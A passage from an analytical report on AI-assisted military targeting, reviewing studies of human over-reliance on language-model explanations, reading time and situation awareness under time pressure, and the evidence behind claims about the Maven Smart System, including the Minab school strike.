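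Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers had assigned the certainty phrases without regard to the model's confidence. When they later analyzed only the responses in which the phrase matched that confidence, readers' discrimination was better than with the usual explanations for all three models. This result is encouraging, but the researchers simulated it from existing responses and did not test matched phrases on new readers.

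Better discrimination did not lead to better answers, however. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Matching the phrases to the model's confidence didn't improve participants' answers, because someone who doubts an answer may still not know a better one. This is less discouraging for targeting, because a commander who doubts that the truck is a launcher can hold fire without knowing what it is.

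Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to write this way from people. Developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations.

### Reliance on the wording alone

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer with a particular opening. These are some of the results:

| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
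|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's | 8% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be easily explained by chance. Readers notice hedges and act on them, which is useful if a model hedges when it is likely to be wrong and harmful if it hedges at other times.

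*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, half of them in English, with only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. When the opening was strongly worded, participants relied on the model about 65% of the time.

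The researchers multiplied this reliance by how often a model's strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o in English, people relied on 66% of such answers, and 11% of the answers were wrong, which gives a 7.5% chance of relying on a mistake. In Japanese, the chance was 11.7%. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but participants also took Japanese hedges less seriously, so the extra hedging did not protect them. A multinational headquarters therefore should not assume that a translated warning will have the same effect.

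Participants never saw the answers, so the experiment shows how strongly wording influences people but not whether they would have noticed a bad explanation. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. Stating a doubtful identification plainly, as in "The truck is a launcher", is therefore likely to encourage people to rely on it.

Hedges may also help by making people check. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. When half of the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", participants agreed with the AI 75% of the time, down from 81% with no hedges, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but" had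 smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

The researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate that a particular reply was wrong. But participants searched the internet more often after a first-person hedge. They also did about as well on replies without a hedge as on replies with one, so perhaps the hedges made them more careful in general. People without AI got 74% right, which means the hedges mostly undid the harm caused by the AI's errors. Targeting staff would gain as much from a hedge only if they had something to check and time to check it.

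### Logic questions and visual puzzles

An explanation usually arrives together with the answer it explains, which makes their effects hard to separate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, revealed them one at a time. They had 27 people solve up to 16 visual puzzles each, in which the task was to find the missing panel of a pattern:

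| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy, while the explanation raised only confidence, by a small but statistically significant 0.2 points. These figures combine written explanations with heatmaps that highlighted parts of the puzzle, so they are not evidence against prose in particular.

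The researchers next compared formats on similar puzzles, with 20 people per format and an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. People who read written explanations agreed with 84% of the AI's correct answers, but found the right answer only 16% of the time when the AI was wrong. For people who saw probabilities instead, the figures were 76% and 38%. Across all the formats tested, the differences in correcting the AI's errors narrowly missed statistical significance, and the differences in agreement were not close to significant. The explanation and probability groups also saw answers from different AI models, so format may not explain the differences between them.

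On logic questions from the American law school admission test, written explanations did much better. Again there were 20 people per format, and ChatGPT-5's answers were right on six questions out of ten:

| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
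| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the AI's explanations, people accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its errors. They must have rejected at least 47.5% of the wrong answers, so their combined $d'$ was at least 1.17, higher than Staff B's. They were the only group that beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. The paper gives identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, so one may be a copying mistake, but the gap in accuracy is large. These results are the best evidence here that a written explanation can help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones.

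The logic study also counts against any general claim that explanations only make people more confident. The most likely reason for the difference is that a logic question contains all the facts it depends on. A reader can check each step of the explanation against the passage, which is harder with a verbal description of a visual pattern. That study also used a newer model, which may have written better explanations.

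If checking is what matters, the weak truck recommendation is more like the visual puzzles. A commander reading it cannot judge whether camouflage could explain the image, because he has neither the image nor a description of the crane arm. With the image note beside it, he could see that camouflage was a poor explanation.

### Explanations that cite evidence

Skilled readers also did fairly well in a trivia tournament. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, paired 23 experienced players with 16 AI systems and recorded 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. Each team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, and could change its mind. One question was which element lies midway between boron and fluorine. The players answered nitrogen. One AI's answer was carbon, with 93% confidence, and the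 other's was nitrogen, with 87%. The team correctly kept its answer.

The teams did better than either the people or the AI systems alone. They did not adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer because of the AI in 1.7%, so excessive caution was the more common mistake. When players and AI disagreed, using the confidence scores to choose between their answers did about as well as chance.

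Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. This result favors prose and agrees with the logic study, because a player can check a cited clue against the question. But the researchers did not assign the explanations at random. The AI systems wrote their own, and those that cited clues may also have been right more often, so the citations may not have caused the difference.

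Coherent reasoning was a sign that an AI's answer was correct, which suggests that fluent prose can help readers judge a recommendation. But the players gave more weight to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. They might therefore trust a model that quoted a signals report accurately but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Teams did worse when an AI agreed with their mistake. When one AI teammate repeated the players' wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, teams failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Similarly, an officer who asks about "the launcher near the bridge" could mistake his own assumption for a second opinion if the model also calls the object a launcher.

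*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on correct ones, though broken or irrelevant links would presumably do neither. Contradictions within an explanation were another useful sign that an answer might be wrong. If a designer has a second model polish each recommendation, it could remove the contradictions without correcting the error behind them.

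### How people use a chatbot they should doubt

In a chat interface the reader can also ask questions, though this may not solve the problem. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies. They had 77 people from two universities use it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip while software recorded their clicks, typing and copying. The researchers then checked how many of the planted errors remained in the finished work.

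People who caught the errors tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit what they pasted. Those who missed them often skipped that first reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot. Some of them hesitated over a wrong reply and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the reply anyway.

These are correlations, so making a careless reader spend longer on the task might not make him careful. The researchers had also warned participants that they might be paid less if they did not use the chatbot, which probably encouraged some reliance. Still, a staff might put together a one-page brief in a similar way, by copying whole sections, and the superior who receives it would not see the hesitation or the follow-up question.

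### From volunteers to a targeting staff

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers, students or trivia players, and the questions had clear answers. A targeting officer has training, other displays to consult and a professional duty to get the answer right. In the quiz experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants knew too little about the subject to improve on the model. An officer who recognises a crane arm has the independent knowledge they lacked, so he should do better.

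But expertise doesn't seem to protect people reliably. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it, though this is weak evidence because people often misjudge their own knowledge. More worryingly, the most skilled trivia teams were especially likely to keep a wrong answer after an AI had agreed with it. In St. John's Navy experiment, the list of options they saw influenced senior officers as strongly as others.

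A working system would also make errors less often than the AI in these experiments, which was wrong on 40% or more of the puzzles, logic questions and medical questions. If a model is wrong once in 50 recommendations, an officer who reviews ten a day will get a wrong one about once a week. After a run of good recommendations, he may well stop looking for errors, and time pressure would make that more likely.

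Feedback may be the largest difference between the trivia teams and targeting staff, who often never learn the right answer. The trivia teams learned it after each question, and the share they got wrong fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament. In another part of the game, they could silence an unreliable AI, and they decided mainly by how often it had recently been right. Eight of the nine teams gained points this way, although 73% of those decisions came later than they should have.

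Training exercises could supply that feedback, because the organisers know what every simulated truck is. They could also plant errors, as Liu and colleagues did, and calculate $d'$ for each display. Even if one officer reviews 100 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, the standard error of his $d'$ is between 0.3 and 0.4, so a test with a single officer on each display could easily miss a difference as large as the one between Staff A and Staff B. With ten officers on each display, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.16, or somewhat more if the officers differ in skill. A test of that size is enough to detect a difference of 0.8 but could still miss one of 0.3.

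## Reading time and awareness of the situation under pressure

In the experiments on logic questions, readers caught more of a model's errors when they could check its explanation against the facts. Checking takes time, and how much depends partly on the format, since a display can contain every fact the reader needs but make them hard to find.

### Equal information, unequal work

Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon made this argument in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). They call two representations *informationally equivalent* if a reader could reconstruct each from the other. The two are also *computationally equivalent* if any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. A map and a list of coordinates can hold the same information, but readers find the nearest ship faster on the map.

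Larkin and Simon divide the reader's work into search (finding the relevant items), recognition (noticing that they form a familiar pattern) and inference (drawing a conclusion). Diagrams mainly reduce search and recognition. A diagram groups items by location, so facts the reader needs together are often side by side, while a text presents them in sequence and may place them several paragraphs apart. Readers who haven't learned to read a diagram benefit little from it.

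If a display describes 60 tracks in one 15-word sentence each, in no particular order, a reader looking for a truck beside a bridge will go through about half the list on average, or some 460 words. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research, so the search takes nearly two minutes. A search box helps only if the reader knows a word used in the sentence about the truck. With a map, the reader looks at the bridge and sees the truck beside it.

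Text and graphs are more evenly matched at showing trends. Hutchins and colleagues argue that the rate and direction of change help an officer judge a threat better than a single reading does. The word "climbing" conveys direction faster than a graph, but only if the writer noticed the climb and chose to mention it. A line of past altitudes, like the one in the Navy prototype, also shows a brief descent that the writer left out.

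Text is least suited to comparing several tracks. Hutchins and colleagues point out that several contacts with up to a dozen data items each easily exceed what a person can remember. Six contacts with twelve items each have 72 values. At eight words per value, a full description takes 576 words and about 2 minutes 25 seconds to read, and a reader who wants to compare speeds must pick six numbers out of six paragraphs. A table lists the speeds in one column. Comparing positions from text is harder still. To find the two closest aircraft among 60 tracks, which form 1,770 pairs, someone working from coordinates would have to calculate distances, whereas a map reader can usually see which two they are.

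### Where sentences do better

The history of a source is a series of events, most of which have no useful place on a map. Here is an invented example:

> An informant reported the launcher on Tuesday. He had heard about it from a driver, who told another officer on Wednesday that he had seen only a tarpaulin.

These 28 words take about seven seconds to read. A diagram of the same history would need labeled boxes and arrows, and the labels would repeat most of the words.

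Sentences also work well for conditional orders. "Watch the truck until 16:00, and ask permission to strike only if it stops away from buildings" is short and clear. A map can show the truck and the buildings, but it has no ordinary symbol for "only if". A flowchart has one, and is probably easier to follow than a paragraph when a procedure has a dozen branches. A sentence is quicker to write and read when there are only one or two conditions.

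### The 2002 test of symbols and readouts

*Building Situation Awareness* (Winters, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2002) reports a Navy experiment that measured how much performance suffers when a fact appears in text instead of in a map symbol. In the experiment, 45 people, most of them on active duty in the Navy, searched a still picture of the Arabian Gulf with nearly 300 tracks. One group had older symbols that showed little more than whether a track was friendly, neutral or hostile and whether it was in the air or at sea. A second group had symbols that also showed the track's type, such as "OT" for a tanker. A third had realistic three-dimensional icons. To learn anything the symbol didn't show, participants moved the cursor to the track and read seven lines of text.

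| Task | Older symbols | Symbols showing type |
|---|---|---|
| Find the 6 tankers among 44 neutral ships | 86.0 s | 35.1 s |
| Count the fighters among 12 suspect aircraft | 29.7 s | 17.3 s |
| Find 3 of 12 friendly aircraft with no IFF reply | about 40 s | about 40 s |

The more informative symbols saved time only when they contained the relevant fact. Both groups had to open the readouts to see a missing IFF reply, so both took more than three seconds per aircraft on that task. With the older symbols, the tanker search took about two seconds per ship. Each check is short, but the total time grows with the number of tracks.

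Winters and colleagues also varied whether the readout appeared next to the track or in a fixed corner. They found no consistent difference, except that participants counted fighters faster with the fixed readout. Participants with the informative symbols averaged 13.2 seconds with the readout in the corner and 21.3 seconds with it next to the track, although they could have counted the fighters without opening it. One possible reason is that people read text beside what they are looking at, even when they don't need it.

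These readouts were short labelled fields, so the experiment provides little evidence about paragraphs. The tracks did not move, and only nine people used each version of the display. The time savings also depended on trusting the symbol, so if the system had mislabelled a cargo ship as a tanker, the reader would have reached the wrong answer faster.

### The arithmetic of 150 words

A 150-word recommendation takes about 38 seconds to read at the average reading speed in Brysbaert's review. He suggests that most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so the range is 30 to 51 seconds. These times cover one reading, without opening an image or checking a source.

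Suppose one person has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours:

$$\frac{24 \times 3{,}600}{1{,}000} \approx 86 \text{ seconds each}$$

Reading takes 44% of that time, leaving about 49 seconds to look at the imagery, consider civilians and decide. Reading all 1,000 recommendations would take ten and a half hours. At an average reading speed, officers could read about 79 words in the 20 seconds they reportedly spent on each name from Lavender, and the captain of the *Vincennes* could have read about 870 in the time he had, if he did nothing else.

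Real staffs work on targets in parallel, so the 86 seconds only illustrates the scale. *Multiteam Systems Handling Time-Sensitive Targets* describes a simulated targeting cell whose members stood around a table with a digital map, watched drone video on a shared screen and phoned their own teams for information. Ten such cells sharing the queue would have more than 14 minutes per target. Staffs also prepare some targets long before a strike. But extra cells don't shorten the queue for a commander who must approve every strike personally, and the recommendation may be the only part of the work he sees.

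### Chat and the main task

While operators read a chat window, they are not watching the map. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, observed this in a simulation of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. Forty-two Navy participants monitored missiles on a map and, when an alert came, chose which missile to send to a new target. A chat box on a second screen showed questions from a superior, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by 07:30.

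Cummings had repeatedly told participants that retargeting came first and chat was their least important task. Many still answered every question before turning to an urgent retargeting problem. She classed participants as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after a retargeting alert. Chatty participants scored lower on a combined measure of decision speed and accuracy, with a correlation of −0.29.

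The relationship is modest and accounts for about 8.5% of the variation in scores. The reported p-value of 0.008 is more consistent with about 80 observations than with 42, so the analysis probably counted more than one session per person. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because she had not planned it. It also cannot show which came first, since people who found retargeting difficult may have turned to the easier questions.

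The messages contained questions and no AI advice, so the result applies only in part to language-model chat. A staff officer usually chooses when to query a model, and the answer normally concerns the target he is working on. Cummings cites earlier research which found that messages disrupted people less when they were relevant to the current task, and that holding messages back until a break in the work also helped. But these operators kept answering chat against clear instructions, so a rule that staff should ignore the chat window when they are busy may not be enough.

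### A 30-second limit

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested the effect of time pressure at the University of Pennsylvania. Their 485 participants answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

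Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on all but one of the questions. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Each question had a 30-second countdown for 228 participants, and the rest had no time limit.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
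| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The last two rows include only questions on which people had opened the chat. In this experiment, people under the time limit did not follow wrong answers more often, but they did follow right answers less often. Their $d'$ fell from about 0.19 to −0.14, so they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones in either condition. The change in how selectively they followed advice was not statistically significant. Some of the drop may come from people who ran out of time before they could follow any advice.

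In the debate about targeting, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, makes the stronger claim that people's odds of accepting a wrong answer from the AI, rather than rejecting it, were about three times as high with the time limit. The figure comes from an analysis that pools all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments and compares following a wrong answer with rejecting it *and* finding the right one. The odds ratio was 3.19 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), so the true effect could be very small or very large.

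The pooled percentages show where the tripling comes from. The middle column below works backwards from the changes that Shaw and Nave report, so its figures are approximate:

| Response to a wrong answer | No added pressure | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

The odds go from 76/18, or about 4, to 80/6, or about 13. Following rose by only about four points. Most of the change happened because people who rejected the chatbot's answer no longer had time to work out the right one. (The 80% is higher than the 72.3% in the single experiment, perhaps because the two analyses treat timeouts differently.)

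This distinction matters for targeting because a commander can hold fire without working out the right answer. The important figure for the commander is how often people follow wrong advice, and the time limit hardly changed it. More worryingly, people followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers even with unlimited time.

The same experiment also gives some support for using AI under pressure. With the 30-second limit, participants got 32.6% of questions right without the chatbot. Those who used it at least twice got 71.3% right when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong, so the chatbot would improve overall accuracy if it were right more than about 35% of the time. Without the limit, that threshold is about 44%. These estimates are rough because people chose for themselves whether to use the chatbot, and they also weight all errors equally, which is a poor assumption for a strike.

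*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) used a task closer to command work than reasoning puzzles are. Twenty-six people played a naval game in which two AI advisers recommended by chat how many aircraft to send to attack and to defend. Players had 30 seconds for each decision while the game continued. Everyone had the same limit, so the study can't show whether more time would have helped. Running the same game with several time limits would test this.

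### Measuring awareness by stopping the clock

Cummings also measured situation awareness by scoring whether participants answered her chat questions correctly. The scores did not differ significantly between quiet and busy periods. She suggests that the questions may not have been sensitive enough, or that answering them may have made some participants lose track of the situation.

Researchers can avoid that interference by freezing the simulation. At a moment the operator cannot predict, they stop the clock and blank the screens. They ask what was happening at that instant, compare the answers with the simulator's own record, and start the simulation again. Mica Endsley developed the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in the late 1980s. Its questions cover each part of situation awareness. For the truck, they might be:

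| Part of situation awareness | Question |
|---|---|
| What is present | When did a sensor last detect the truck? |
| What it means | Which report disagrees with the launcher label? |
| What is likely next | How far from its last position could the truck be in ten minutes? |

Researchers then calculate the share of correct answers to each kind of question. The Navy prototype's testers stopped their scenarios in a similar way but asked which tracks mattered most.

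The freeze method is partly a memory test because the screens are blank when the operator answers. An officer who knows where the display shows the age of a sighting doesn't need to memorise it, so he will score badly even if he could have found it in a second. This could unfairly favour prose, because someone who has just read a paragraph may remember its sentences, while someone using a table relies on being able to look at it. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on and time how long the operator takes to answer. This includes the time spent searching the display, which the freeze method doesn't measure.

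The choice of questions can bias the result too. A commander who has spent 38 seconds reading about one truck may answer every question about it correctly but miss an aircraft that appeared while they were reading. Hutchins and colleagues warn that a single aircraft flying straight at the ship can cause "task fixation". A fair comparison of formats must therefore include questions about tracks that the recommendation doesn't mention.

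### When a summary saves time

Defenders of written recommendations can reply that these calculations use the wrong comparison, because much of what a targeting staff receives is already text. Without a summary, an officer who receives 20 reports of 300 words each has 6,000 words to read, which takes about 25 minutes. With a 150-word summary, he could read the summary and three of the reports in under four and a half minutes.

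This is a good argument, and the time saving is hard to dispute. If $R$ is the time needed to read all the reports, $s$ the time for the summary and $c$ the share of the reports that the officer checks afterwards, the summary saves time whenever

$$s + cR < R, \quad\text{or}\quad c < 1 - \frac{s}{R}$$

Here $s/R$ is 2.5%, so the summary saves time unless he rereads nearly everything. By the same formula, a summary of six fields loses time if he could have read the fields themselves in five seconds, because $s$ is then larger than $R$.

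A reader who skips some of the reports may miss evidence against the identification. Suppose that one of the 20 reports contradicts the identification and the summary omits that report. The reader has a 15% chance of finding it if he opens three reports at random, and no chance if he opens only those the summary cites.

Researchers could test the reply by giving trained staff the same sets of reports and randomly assigning them to work with the reports alone, with a written summary added, or with a short table of the main facts added. Some summaries would omit or play down a contradicting report. The researchers would know the right answer in every case, and would vary the deadline from leaving no time for checking to leaving plenty. They would record decision times, which reports staff opened, how well staff told good recommendations from bad ones, and their answers to questions asked while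 the simulation was frozen.

The assistant should also be live, with staff deciding whether and how to consult it. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that this is different from showing people a ready-made "AI-generated answer". If staff with summaries decide faster and still catch the omitted reports when they have time to check, the reply holds. If they catch fewer than staff with the reports alone, even under the longest deadline, the summary is discouraging them from checking. If the table saves as much time with fewer missed contradictions, the benefit comes from condensing the reports and doesn't require prose.

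## Claims that chat interfaces improve understanding, and the evidence for them

Defenders of written recommendations can argue that prose saves reading time, and also that a good paragraph explains how the facts about a target are related. Maps, scores and checklists mostly leave the reader to work that out.

### The best case for prose

Evidence about a target comes from many places. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. According to CSIS, some of that data came as printouts from terminals in different locations. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), says that language models can process thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns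 across time. A map shows such patterns poorly because it mostly shows the present. To take an invented example, a model might write, "A covered lorry has left this depot on each of the last five Tuesdays, and a fuel tanker followed it every time". That sentence combines ten detections that nobody would see on the screen together.

Prose can also give the reasons for a recommendation. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he had little idea why the software had flagged them. A sentence of explanation would at least have given him reasoning he could question. In the experiment with law-school logic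 questions, written explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes.

A reader can ask a chat interface follow-up questions, including ones that a fixed display can't answer because its designer didn't foresee them. A question such as "Has anyone photographed this truck from the side?" can make the software retrieve a record it missed the first time.

Finally, many people involved in a strike have never trained on the specialist displays. A legal adviser may not know that a yellow cloverleaf means "unknown", or that a target's true position falls outside the ellipse in one case in 20. She can read a paragraph without learning either convention, and so can an officer from an allied army.

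These are good arguments, but a competent staff officer already does all of this when briefing a commander. A language model's main advantage is that it can brief the commander on thousands of targets, at any hour. Only evidence can show whether this helps anyone understand a target better, and most of the public claims are about something else.

### What the public claims measure

The claims that mention understanding are the vaguest. In April 2025 NATO announced that its version of Maven "enhances intelligence fusion and targeting, battlespace awareness and planning, and accelerated decision-making". Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's joint headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, said in March 2026 that the alliance was installing it "to improve our situational understanding and decision making". Morley was describing an aim rather than a result, and he cautiously added that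 NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

In documentation reviewed by CSIS, Palantir promises to "imbue Warfighters and decisionmakers with real-time understanding". The passage describes a live view of the battlefield that all users share, so the claim is about the map, not the chat window. Scale AI's demonstration of Donovan shows what an assistant can write but provides no evidence of what a reader learns from the text.

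The claims with numbers are easier to assess. Most appear in the CSIS explainer. The staffing comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

| Claim | Who makes it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data once took 97% of analysts' time | Drew Cukor | Speed, from memory |
| One system now does the work of eight or nine | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | Number of systems |
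| The number of users doubled every six months for over two years | Palantir | Adoption |
| About 20 people match a cell that had over 2,000 | CSET | Staffing |
| Language models make targeting five times faster | An unnamed NGA official | Speed |
| Capacity rose from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day | Katrina Manson | Volume |
| US forces struck over 1,000 targets in 24 hours | CSIS | Volume |

None of these measures comprehension or decision quality. Adoption comes closest to measuring satisfaction, but only weakly, because officers use the software that holds their data whether or not they like it. The often-repeated figure of 80,000 users is partly a projection by CSIS, which applied Palantir's claimed growth rate to a reported 20,000 users in May 2025.

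In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider effort to connect the services' sensors, commanders and weapons, of which Maven is a core part. The office also found that the Pentagon had not specified concrete goals and tracked progress towards them, and had limited awareness of the lessons from earlier experiments. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

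### Twenty people against two thousand

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the assessment CSIS quotes, the 2023 and 2024 exercises showed that the corps could match the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in US history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the earlier one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". In its own summary, CSET says the corps can target artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history.

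The corps's result from 2023 and 2024 is impressive if it holds up, but it is unlikely to have much to do with language models. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024. The corps may have tried smaller models before then, but data integration and computer vision are much more likely explanations.

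The two staff counts may also cover different things. The 20 people were in the cell, whereas the 2,000 seem to include people who gave support from elsewhere. A like-for-like count would add to the 20 the engineers who kept Maven running and the people who labelled images to train its detectors. The comparison is also between a war and an exercise, in which the targets are not trying to survive. Sensors and networks improved during the two decades between them.

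The claim has also become stronger in retelling. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the CSET report and states that Maven cut the time needed "to accurately target by a factor of 100". The ratio of 2,000 people to 20 is also 100, so the figure may describe a saving in staff rather than time. Matching an earlier cell's performance with a hundredth of the people would be a large gain in productivity, but it would not mean that each target took a hundredth of the time. It would not show that the targeting was accurate either, since a cell can quickly process a target that it has misidentified.

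### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

The claim that most directly credits language models concerns targeting speed. According to GZERO Media, Manson says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. In her book, an unnamed NGA official says that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. A rise from 1,000 to 5,000 is also fivefold, so these are probably two versions of one estimate rather than independent evidence.

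The official worked for the agency that produced Maven's computer-vision models, while another office managed Maven's text functions. The estimate is therefore less likely to be a boast about the official's own product, but it may be second-hand. It also isn't clear what "process" means, which matters because a target that software has detected and ranked is much further from a strike than one a lawyer has reviewed.

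Cukor's recollection gives a rough way to check where the gains came from. Suppose a target once took 100 minutes of work, with 97 spent collecting data and 3 analysing it. If better data integration made the collecting about 14 times faster, it would take 7 minutes and the whole job would take 10, which is the full tenfold gain without any computer vision.

A further fivefold gain would bring the total down to 2 minutes. A language model could not achieve this just by helping people think, because even if the analysis took no time at all, 7 minutes of collecting would remain. The model would also have to find and assemble records faster. So if the fivefold figure is right, and Cukor's split is even roughly right, most of the gain comes from fetching information and not from understanding it. (Both figures are loose, and the boundary between collecting and analysing is not sharp.)

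Some of the gain may come from faster paperwork. Palantir's documentation describes a feature that uses a language model to help staff find the policies on sharing intelligence with allies, a notoriously slow process. Faster clearance could speed up an operation considerably without changing what any commander knows about a target.

More targets also leave less time to review each one. If 20 people each spent a 12-hour shift only reviewing targets, they could give each of 1,000 targets a day about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 5,000 targets, they would have under three minutes for each. If 2% of the proposed targets were wrong, the number of wrong ones would rise from 20 a day to 100. This calculation combines two claims from different settings, so it is only an illustration, but it is consistent with Manson's view that the pace is eroding people's ability to verify what the system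 shows them.

### The first day of the Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven, but cites no source for the earlier limit.

By Manson's account, Maven could already process 1,000 targets a day without language models, so the tenfold comparison, even if correct, is not evidence for them. It doesn't rule out a contribution from them either, because the supply of aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can hit in a day. Staff had also compiled part of the target list long before the war, so the total reflects years of preparation as well as the software's output that day.

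*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours and that, before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. This claim about speed comes from people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into a strike that went badly wrong.

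### What is known about Minab

US forces also struck a girls' school by mistake that day, in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 5 March that an initial inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that officials meant to withhold the full report until after the elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. Most of what the public knows about Maven's part in the strike therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished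 inquiry.

Those officials describe several failures. US records still listed the site, once part of a military compound, as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

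The White House's demand for an overwhelming first strike left less time to check targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut civilian harm reduction teams by about 90%. Central Command, which carried out the attack, had its team reduced from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. The officials are not sure such a review would have raised doubts.

In the reported overreliance on Maven's AI, some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

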